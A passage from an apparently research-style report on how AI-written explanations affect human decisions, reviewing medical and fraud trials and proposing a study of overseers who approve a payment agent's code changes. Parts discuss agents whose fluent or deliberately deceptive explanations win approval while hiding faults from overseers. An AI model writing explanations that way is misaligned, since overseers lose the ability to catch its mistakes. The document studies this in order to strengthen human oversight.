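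The medical measures can still be partly used when there is no single right answer, with the company's weights for its goals as the utility. In the staged rollout example, the company's policy scored the staged rollout 7.7 and immediate approval 4.1. If an explanation moves 30 of every 100 overseers from the staged rollout to immediate approval, it lowers the average score by 0.3 × 3.6 = 1.08 points per decision. Under the customers' weights the loss is 1.62 points, and under the sales department's there is a gain of 0.06. The company could easily reject an explanation that did harm under all three sets of weights. Here it has to decide whose goals count, but the possible gain is tiny compared with the possible losses.

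This use of values concordance is an extrapolation, but Hullman and colleagues describe a similar method. Researchers first find out what people in a given setting value, then give those values to new participants as the scoring rule. Hullman and colleagues warn that their framework doesn't apply when people act on private values that nobody has specified.

Knowledge tests remain useful even when the choice between options has no right answer, because factual questions about the options still have one. If overseers who see the explanation get fewer of the six questions right than overseers who see only the proposal, the company has good reason to withdraw the explanation, whichever weights it eventually adopts.

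## What have experiments found when explanations are scored by decisions?

Several recent trials tested explanations written by language models. In most of them, people who saw the explanations followed more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. A trial with radiologists is the main exception.

The participants in these trials judged moles, prescriptions, scans and competition entries. None oversaw an AI agent, so applying the results to payment overseers is an extrapolation.

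### Following good and bad advice alike

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to judge from photographs whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 moles twice, once with an AI's help and once without. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and how confident it was. Some people saw nothing else, while others also saw a heatmap of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can analyse pictures.

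The table shows how the AI's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was higher with the explanations because the AI was right five times out of six. The overall differences between the four displays were not statistically significant, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did (p = 0.035).

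The misleading explanations rarely contained invented details. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation read, in part, "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign, and the mole was somewhat asymmetrical, so a reader without medical training had little reason to object. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone. More cautious explanations might have done less damage.

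A trial with 257 medical students in China had a similar result. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each student 15 exam questions that asked which of five drugs a patient should take. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and divided the points again. Half the students also saw an explanation of the recommendation.

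When the AI was right, students who saw explanations put an average of 93.7% on the correct drug, compared with 87.4% for those who saw only the recommendation. When it was wrong, they put 9.4% on the correct drug, compared with 14.3%. The net gain was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points.

Khanna and colleagues call this a paradox and argue that AI systems should sometimes withhold explanations. They have good evidence of harm, but also good evidence that explaining everything was better than explaining nothing. Their estimate that selective explanations would be worth billions of dollars a year in healthcare is a large extrapolation from students answering exam questions.

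The averages combine two much larger effects. Among students whose first judgement was wrong, an explanation of correct advice raised the probability they put on the right drug from 75% to 88%. Among students whose first judgement was right, an explanation of wrong advice lowered that probability from 36% to 21%. The second effect is more worrying for oversight, because an overseer who has already noticed that the retry rule could charge customers twice might drop the objection after reading a fluent explanation.

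Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty helps. Half the students saw a single recommendation, and the others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Explanations of wrong advice lowered students' performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities, so the researchers concluded that showing uncertainty makes the problem worse.

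Showing probabilities may not make explanations more harmful. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities put more on the right drug than students who saw a single recommendation, both with explanations (11.6% against 7.3%) and without (18.2% against 10.4%). Explanations lowered the figure by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and 3.1 points for the others, but the first group had more to lose because the probabilities had protected them. The difference between the two drops is also only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

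### Does expertise protect people?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without help, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by about 26 points, while seeing the prediction with a written explanation raised it by about 18. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

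Those figures come from the 2025 preprint. The final article appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and two university accounts of it describe the same pattern. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports for MIT that clinicians did best with only a prediction and that language-model explanations helped them least. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice.

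Both findings are weaker than they sound. In the preprint, the difference between the prediction alone and the written explanation was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better). The other finding is weak because physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a rash anyway, adopting the AI's wrong answer leaves the score unchanged. The rate at which physicians adopted the AI's mistakes would be more informative.

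A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives somewhat better evidence that expertise helps. Xu and colleagues found that the students were about 7 percentage points more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right, after adjusting for other characteristics. Some of this difference may reflect the physicians' greater skill at diagnosis, since a skilled person will sometimes get the right answer when the AI doesn't.

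In the prescription trial, knowing more didn't seem to protect students from misleading explanations. The more competent students who were suitably unsure of their answers lost 12.4 points from explanations of wrong advice and gained only 3.6 from explanations of right advice. Overconfident students who knew less benefited the most. People who know more can catch more mistakes, but they also have more correct judgements for a persuasive explanation to overturn. So a company shouldn't assume that its senior engineers are safe from misleading explanations.

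### When explanations add nothing to advice

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a real competition. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, had invited ideas for making healthcare fairer. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 of the entries, making 3,002 decisions to pass or reject one. They worked alone, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

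The finding on whether explained advice was better than no advice changed between versions of the research. The 2025 version reports that people made better decisions with AI recommendations, explained or not, than they did alone. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version finds that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. In both versions, adding reasons to a recommendation made people more likely to follow it but did not improve their decisions.

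The newest version also finds that the harm occurred when the AI gave reasons for rejecting an entry. People became especially likely to follow it then, so they turned down more ideas that an expert panel would have passed. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, reports that people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time both with and without reasons, compared with 54% when they couldn't see its advice. The reasons therefore seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many, which an overall approval rate could easily miss.

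The standard for a correct decision was the opinion of four experts, not how the ideas turned out, so some of the "wrong" rejections may have been reasonable disagreements about whether an idea was promising.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were. Their 320 online participants were given a few facts about a person and predicted either whether the person had a high income or whether the person, a student, would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

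Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on reliance, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing, but they slowed people down. About 30% of participants who saw predictions alone or neutral explanations outperformed the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either kind of persuasive explanation, though this difference could be due to chance.

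Marusich and colleagues looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions to find out why greater reliance on a fairly accurate AI hadn't raised accuracy. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits what happened with the moles and the prescriptions. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the predictions themselves helped.

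All of these explanations supported what the AI had actually predicted. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which language models wrote explanations to deceive people about misinformation. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. A deceptive explanation can use whatever is most convincing because it doesn't have to fit the facts. An AI agent that deliberately hid a fault could therefore give a more misleading explanation than those in the other trials.

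### Radiologists who did better with explanations

The strongest contrary result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist typed in a diagnosis for 20 real cases, based on a short description of the patient and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

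| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed right diagnoses | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed wrong diagnoses | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the explanation was also correct.

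When scored by radiologists' decisions, step-by-step explanations beat short answers by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists who saw them followed more of the AI's correct diagnoses and about the same share of its wrong ones, which is what a good explanation should achieve. But radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that relied on their ratings would have missed the advantage.

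However, the step-by-step group also got better advice. Asking a language model to reason step by step can improve its answer as well as its explanation, and here GPT-4 was right about one more case in 20. That alone could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways to separate the explanation from the advice:

- When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the advantage remained. The odds of a right diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with short answers (p = 0.016).
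- When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage was 7.0 points but no longer statistically significant (−0.9 to 14.9).
- When they adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts, it shrank to about 2.5 points. This adjustment may be too strict, because a step-by-step explanation has to be longer and partly works by making people take longer.
- When they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 89.6% with short answers. This difference was not significant.

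The last comparison comes closest to testing the explanation alone. Its result is in the same direction as the main result, but it leaves out the cases where the formats differed, which Spitzer and colleagues argue were the ones where AI support made the most difference. The trial is strong evidence that step-by-step advice was better than no advice, and moderate evidence that the explanation itself contributed.

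Spitzer and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that the explanations helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. When given step-by-step explanations, radiologists followed about 30% of its wrong diagnoses, no fewer than when given short answers. Step-by-step explanations seem to have done better than short answers because the advice was better and radiologists were more willing to follow it when it was right. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so most radiologists would have done better by following it more often.

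The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly, given that doctors are trained to consider several possibilities. Radiologists usually accepted the first diagnosis on the list even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a long list looks complete and so discourages people from considering anything else. Patient decision aids also list options, but those are the treatments a patient can choose, while a list of possible diagnoses can omit the true one. Similarly, an explanation that listed five possible faults in the retry rule might stop an overseer from looking for others.

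### What the reviews add

Other studies also report benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, counted 34 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported a positive effect, six a mixed effect, four no effect and one a negative effect. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, reports an improvement in its title. So does *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions. Its researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations to control the bias, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the findings apply to real systems.

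These results make it hard to argue that explanations generally do harm. But a tally gives small and large studies the same weight. A study can also report a benefit because people with explained advice did better than people with no AI, even if the advice alone caused the whole improvement. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues that avoided this problem by comparing explained predictions with predictions alone. It found that explanations based on features or rules often made no difference to people's performance.

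*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a larger meta-analysis, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses occurred in decision tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The radiologists fit this pattern, since they improved with GPT-4's help but remained less accurate than GPT-4. The meta-analysis mainly concerns the value of combining people with AI, so it provides little evidence on whether explaining the AI's advice is worthwhile.

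### What might account for the differences?

In every trial where explanations make people follow more of the AI's advice, right or wrong, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the effects in the mole experiment stayed the same with a less accurate AI, written explanations would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. For the prescriptions, the threshold would be about 44%. But the effects might change, because people may become more suspicious of an AI that is often wrong.

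The threshold can be much higher when mistakes do more harm. Suppose the payment agent recommends releasing every proposal, and its explanations affect overseers as the written explanations affected people judging moles. Out of 100 proposals, overseers would approve an extra 80 × 0.048 = 3.84 sound ones and 20 × 0.065 = 1.3 faulty ones. With the company's utilities of 1 for releasing a sound proposal and −3 for releasing a faulty one, the extra sound approvals would add 3.84 points and the extra faulty ones would subtract 3.9. The explanations would therefore be worth almost nothing here, even though they improved accuracy for moles and would increase approvals.

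The order in which people make their own diagnosis and see the AI's may also matter. In the skin experiments, half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first. Both groups were equally accurate after a second look. But among physicians given written explanations, seeing the AI's diagnosis first increased by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

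Letting people decide first is sensible advice, but it may not be enough. The students in the prescription trial always gave their own answer first, and explanations still led some of them to abandon correct judgements. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones had little effect. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence. That influence helps when the advice is good but does harm when it isn't, so the case for letting people decide first is strongest when the AI makes mistakes they could catch.

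People's ability to check an explanation may matter even more, as Fok and Weld argued. A radiologist can compare each step of an explanation with the scan, but someone without medical training can't easily judge whether a mole's border is irregular enough to be suspicious. An early version of the competition study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, offers some support. Adding reasons to GPT-4's recommendations to reject an entry made no difference to how often people complied when the grounds were factual. When the grounds were a matter of opinion, people followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

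Another 2026 experiment produced weaker evidence than Cohen and colleagues first suggested. SmarterArticles' blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes their studies, in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. Cohen and colleagues first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In an August revision, they dropped the phrase, reported that the differences among the four kinds of support were not quite significant (p = 0.055), and concluded that no single kind works for every task.

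Even an explanation that people could check won't help if they don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who were shown that explanation missed the instruction.

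The researchers had hidden the instruction in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. In general, participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it didn't. This is efficient, but risky for an overseer who expects to approve. If the payment agent recommends a release that the overseer already favours, the overseer may skip the sentence about late confirmations.

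None of these trials isolated why the results differed. The radiologists differed from the people judging moles in their expertise, their task, the kind of explanation they saw and how much they could check. To find out which of these matters, researchers would have to vary one at a time, for example by giving the same explanation to people who could open the underlying evidence and people who couldn't.

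### Did anyone measure understanding?

These trials measured decisions much more carefully than understanding. None of them appears to have tested whether people who saw an explanation knew more about the options, the risks or the odds, as a trial of a patient decision aid would. Khanna and colleagues tested students' medical knowledge, but only beforehand. Spillner and colleagues used a hidden instruction to check whether people had read an explanation, but this didn't test whether they had understood it.

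Some trials measured whether people's confidence matched their accuracy, which is at least related to understanding. Explanations made the medical students more confident even when the AI was wrong, raising their average certainty score from 0.84 to 0.89. Among the people judging moles, confidence matched accuracy less well when a written explanation supported a wrong prediction. For the physicians, however, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy less than the other kinds did, but they may have helped them recognise when they were likely to be wrong, which is useful if an unsure physician can ask a dermatologist.

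The medical literature has the same gap. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of 20 studies, found none that assessed whether clinicians understood the AI's explanations or whether the explanations influenced their decisions. In the review of medical imaging, 25 of the 33 studies that measured understanding reported an improvement, but they typically relied on ratings of how clear the explanation was. In one study that tested clinicians' comprehension directly, the results often differed from what they thought they had understood.

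Better understanding doesn't necessarily change decisions either. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, in which a language model turned technical charts about an AI's predictions into stories. Readers tended to do much better on tests of how well they understood the AI's reasoning, but they agreed with its decisions just as often as before. Those decisions had no right answer, so the study couldn't show whether readers who understood more also decided better.

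## How would a study catch an explanation that wins approval and harms understanding?

Such a study would have to measure both understanding and decisions in the same overseers, and no published trial appears to have done so, though researchers have tried many of the parts separately. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report of a research seminar, outlines a study that nobody seems to have run. Nurses would decide which of ten patients gets the only free intensive-care bed, first alone and then with an AI's ranking. Some of the nurses would also see an explanation of the ranking. The researchers would report results separately for right and wrong rankings, and would keep nurses' opinions of their own understanding separate from their results on a test of it.

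The design below follows a similar plan and adds the medical measures. Its application to payment overseers is a proposal throughout.

### Before anyone reads an explanation

The overseers begin by weighting the company's goals and saying what they think its policy is. The researchers hide these answers from the agent so that it can't tailor its case to them. Each overseer then looks at a proposal without an explanation, chooses to approve it, hold it or try a staged rollout, and estimates the chance that it is faulty.

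If participants answer before they get advice, researchers can see who changed their mind and in which direction. Final accuracy alone would not show how often people gave up a correct answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and rate their confidence before discussing five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model. In the dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants switched to the AI's suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong.

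But people who have committed to an answer may be harder to persuade, and real overseers usually see a proposal and its explanation together. So the researchers could ask for a first judgement on only a random half of the proposals, and check whether the explanations have the same effect on the other half.

### Five groups of overseers

The researchers then assign each overseer at random to one of five groups. Everyone can open the same code and test records.

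| Group | What it sees about the retry rule | Purpose | Closest trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Only the proposal | Baseline | Many |
| The agent's own | Whatever the agent writes | The explanation under test | Many, though with AI answers and predictions |
| Balanced | The options, their benefits, harms and odds, and what nobody has tested | Shows what a better explanation could achieve | Arguments for and against an AI's answer |
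| Empty | "This change improves how the system retries payments" | Shows the effect of merely having some text | Several |
| Persuasive | The strongest case for immediate approval, whether or not the change is sound | Checks that the study can detect harm | AI advisers told to argue for wrong answers |

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends including a group that sees no explanations. For studies that compare explanations, it also recommends a group that sees something like random ones. This second group is useful because text can influence people whatever it contains. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study in which empty explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier.

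Experts may notice that an explanation is empty. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) had three professional analysts check online purchases for fraud. Some explanations of the AI's risk score listed randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts were less confident with these than with real explanations and had a much lower opinion of the information they were given. The novices in Shymanski and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, had been equally satisfied with real and empty explanations. But the analysts' decisions were about equally good with real, random and irrelevant explanations. Researchers therefore still have to check whether an explanation improves experts' decisions, even when the experts clearly prefer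 it to an empty one.

The experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which half of the AI model's answers were wrong, comes closest to having the balanced group.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
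| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures show that people did this just as well with the reasoning trace. With the two-sided explanation, people were mainly more cautious, accepting fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. A payment company would probably still prefer it, since faulty releases cost more than delays. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the seven-point gap between 54.2% and 46.9% could be chance.

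The persuasive group serves as a positive control, a group in which the study should detect harm if its method works. If the study doesn't detect harm from an explanation designed to mislead, its failure to detect harm from the agent's own explanation is very weak evidence that the explanation is harmless. Jones and colleagues found that an AI adviser that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback on their answers, and 21% of the time when they did. The overseers therefore shouldn't learn how they did until the study is over.

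The researchers would need to pilot the persuasive text, since extreme language had less effect than neutral language in Marusich and colleagues' trial. They would also need to treat the overseers fairly. Jones and colleagues told participants in advance that the study involved some deception and explained it fully afterwards. A payment company should do the same, and make sure no proposal from the study reaches the live system.

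### Mixing sound and faulty proposals

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), suggests that AI companies measure how often their staff override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. Researchers have planted failures to test the automated monitors that watch such agents, but according to the report, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Someone who rejected every proposal would get a perfect score on the suggested measure, so the test needs sound proposals too.

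The study should use a realistic share of faulty proposals, because people are readier to assume that everything is fine when faults are rare. In an earlier experiment on fraud, half the purchases were fraudulent and the researchers measured accuracy. Explanations seemed to help. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, but used the real fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and counted the money lost through each kind of mistake. This time they found no benefit. They changed several things at once, so we don't know which mattered most, but each change made the experiment more like the analysts' real job. The equivalent for the payment system is to make one proposal in five faulty and use the company's own costs for each mistake.

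The faults should also vary. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. They fixed 8% of these defects in one task and 75% in another. If the payment study used only a few faults, its results would depend heavily on which ones the researchers happened to choose. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a study that planted 36 errors in a paper written by an AI agent and gave the same paper to reviewers with and without an AI auditing tool, which makes the two groups easy to compare. A larger study could draw ten faults for each overseer from a pool of about 60, using the same pool for every group.

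Researchers should plant a fault in the agent's code before asking the agent to explain the code. If they plant it afterward, the explanation will describe code that no longer exists. Better still, they could use the agent's own past mistakes, with the explanations it gave at the time.

The overseers should know how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. Some researchers leave out such details to make an experiment more realistic, since people at work rely on their own experience. In a blog post, Hullman replies that participants then fill the gaps with different guesses, which together may not resemble real work. Payment overseers would normally know something about the agent's record anyway.

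### What to measure, and in what order

Every decision contributes to the approval rate and to discrimination. Immediate approval counts as approval, while holding a proposal and choosing a staged rollout both count as withholding it. For a few proposals near the end, the overseers also answer further questions, in this order:

1. How conflicted do they feel about the decision?
2. How good was the information they had?
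3. What do they know about the options, risks and odds?
4. What weights would they now give to the company's goals?

The knowledge test comes after the ratings because taking a test can lower people's opinion of their own understanding, and late in the session because its questions could make the overseers more careful with later proposals. The question about information has to make sense to every group, including the one with no explanation to rate. In the earlier fraud experiment, analysts answered questions about relevance and usefulness only when they had seen explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked about confidence and the quality of information in every condition, and found that real explanations raised the share of "I'm sure" answers by more than ten percentage points without improving decisions.

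Researchers should also record what people open, run and read. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of 71 tasks with a hidden defect. In 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. An explanation might help at any of these points, or do harm by persuading people they needn't check.

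Trials with AI have combined some of these measures. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 clinicians saw an AI's findings on chest X-rays with no explanation, a highlighted image, a written explanation, or both. The study tested whether they could tell right findings from wrong ones, and the clinicians also said how useful they found the explanations. Nobody appears to have added the medical measures to such a trial.

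### A warning rule

The researchers should publish a rule for what counts as a warning before they collect any data, so that they can't choose their measure after seeing the results. One possible rule has two parts. An explanation triggers a warning if, compared with no explanation,

- approval or ratings rise, and
- at least one of these falls by more than its margin: knowledge (8 points out of 100), the share of choices that fit the overseer's earlier weights (10 percentage points), or discrimination (0.25 on the d′ scale).

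Both the rise and the fall must also be statistically significant. The margins are invented. Eight points is about half of one question on the six-question test. If overseers keep approving 85% of sound proposals, a fall of 0.25 in d′ raises their approval of faulty ones from 40% to about 50%. The company should also check the choices against its own policy.

A harmful explanation that is unpopular is also bad, but the company is less likely to adopt it by mistake. Decisional conflict can rise or fall for good reasons, so it isn't part of the rule and is more useful for interpreting the other results.

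A rise in approval alone doesn't trigger a warning, because the extra approvals may be deserved. For example, if overall approval rises from 76% to 84%, the overseers may be approving 95% of sound proposals instead of 85%, or 80% of faulty ones instead of 40%.

### Several tests, and tests that find nothing

Each extra measure adds a chance of a false alarm. If an explanation is popular and harmless, each of the three tests for harm might still have a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With four such kinds of explanation there are 12 tests, and the chance rises to about 46%.

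A common remedy is Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. With three tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next 0.05/2, and the largest 0.05. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used this method in experiments where language models stood in for people and judged an AI's energy forecasts with and without written explanations.

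The correction also makes real harm harder to detect, which may be worse for the payment company than a false alarm. A false alarm means someone has to rewrite an explanation or repeat a study, but if the study misses real harm, overseers might approve faulty releases for months. The company could reasonably correct for the number of tests before publishing a claim that an explanation is harmful, but use the uncorrected results to decide whether to delay introducing it.

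A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an explanation is safe. In the fraud study, analysts who saw only the AI's risk score caught 49% of frauds. With the three kinds of real explanation, they caught between 38% and 41%, while approving slightly more purchases and feeling more confident in their decisions. This looks very much like the pattern the warning rule is meant to detect. Amarasinghe and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy measures such as this one, but each condition had only about 75 frauds (15% of 500 purchases). With so few, a ten-point fall could easily be chance, and the study could easily miss a real fall of that size. The analysts also caught no more frauds with random or irrelevant explanations, which came last, so tiredness or practice may have played a part.

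To show that an explanation is safe, researchers need evidence that any harm is small. Lukassen and colleagues decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible if it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by between 0.84 and 1.20. In one comparison, the estimated odds ratio was 1.25, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.18. The difference wasn't significant, but there was only about a 35% probability that the effect was negligible.

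The payment study should therefore have three verdicts for each explanation. An explanation that meets the rule triggers a warning. The researchers clear an explanation if, on all three measures of harm, the confidence intervals rule out a fall as large as the margin. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the company either collects more data or treats the explanation as untested.

### Reading all the scores together

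Suppose the study produces these invented results. The approval figures for the agent's own explanation come from the earlier payoff example.

| | No explanation | The agent's own | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the information (1–5) | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Decisional conflict (0–100) | 38 | 22 | 45 |
| Knowledge (0–100) | 68 | 55 | 82 |
| Choices that fit the earlier weights | 70% | 58% | 79% |
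| Sound proposals approved | 85% | 95% | 84% |
| Faulty proposals approved | 40% | 80% | 25% |
| All proposals approved | 76% | 92% | 72% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.29 | 0.80 | 1.67 |

With the agent's explanation, knowledge falls by 13 points, concordance by 12 percentage points and d′ by 0.49. If these changes are statistically significant, the explanation triggers the warning on all three measures. The company would miss this if it recorded only ratings, conflict and approval, because the explanation looks like a clear success on those measures. Conflict, for example, falls from just above O'Connor's threshold for delaying a decision to below her threshold for carrying one out.

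People could know less after reading an explanation than after reading nothing, most likely because the overseers without an explanation opened the test record while the others felt they didn't need to. The log of what people opened would show whether this happened. The researchers should also check the scores on each question. If most of the lost points come from the question about what the agent never tested, adding one sentence to the explanation might solve much of the problem. If people did worse on every question, they were probably not looking at the evidence at all.

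The fall in conflict makes this result more worrying, because overseers who feel sure have little reason to ask for help. If the empty explanation lowered conflict and knowledge about as much as the agent's explanation did, the cause would be the mere presence of a reassuring text, and rewriting the agent's arguments might not help.

The balanced explanation does worse than no explanation on the measures a company is most likely to collect. Its ratings are slightly lower, it raises conflict from 38 to 45, and it reduces approval. But its readers know more, choose more consistently with their earlier priorities, and are better at telling sound proposals from faulty ones. Out of every 100 proposals, they withhold approval from three more faulty ones and about one more sound one than overseers who get no explanation. Their extra conflict is probably an accurate response to risks they hadn't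 known about, though the company should check the subscales for causes it could fix.

Real results would often be mixed. If the agent's explanation lowered knowledge but left discrimination unchanged, the overseers might be relying on a good cue in the explanation, such as a clear statement about gaps in testing, without learning much else. That would be acceptable for routine changes but risky if the agent later stopped giving the cue. If knowledge rose and discrimination fell, the agent might be teaching true facts while arguing too strongly for approval. The rule would trigger a warning in either case if the explanation was popular, but the two problems call for different remedies.

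### How many overseers would it take?

Suppose the company wants to be able to detect a rise in the share of faulty proposals approved from 40% to 50%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which is called 80% power. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. The number of independent decisions on faulty proposals needed in each group is

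n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384

One person's decisions aren't independent, though, because a careless overseer tends to approve more faulty proposals than a careful one. If each overseer judges m faulty proposals and the correlation between any two decisions by the same overseer is ρ, researchers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions as they would if the decisions were independent. With ten faulty proposals per overseer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 730 decisions, or 73 overseers.

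| Faulty proposals per overseer | Decisions needed per group | Overseers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 538 | 108 |
| 10 | 730 | 73 |
| 20 | 1,114 | 56 |

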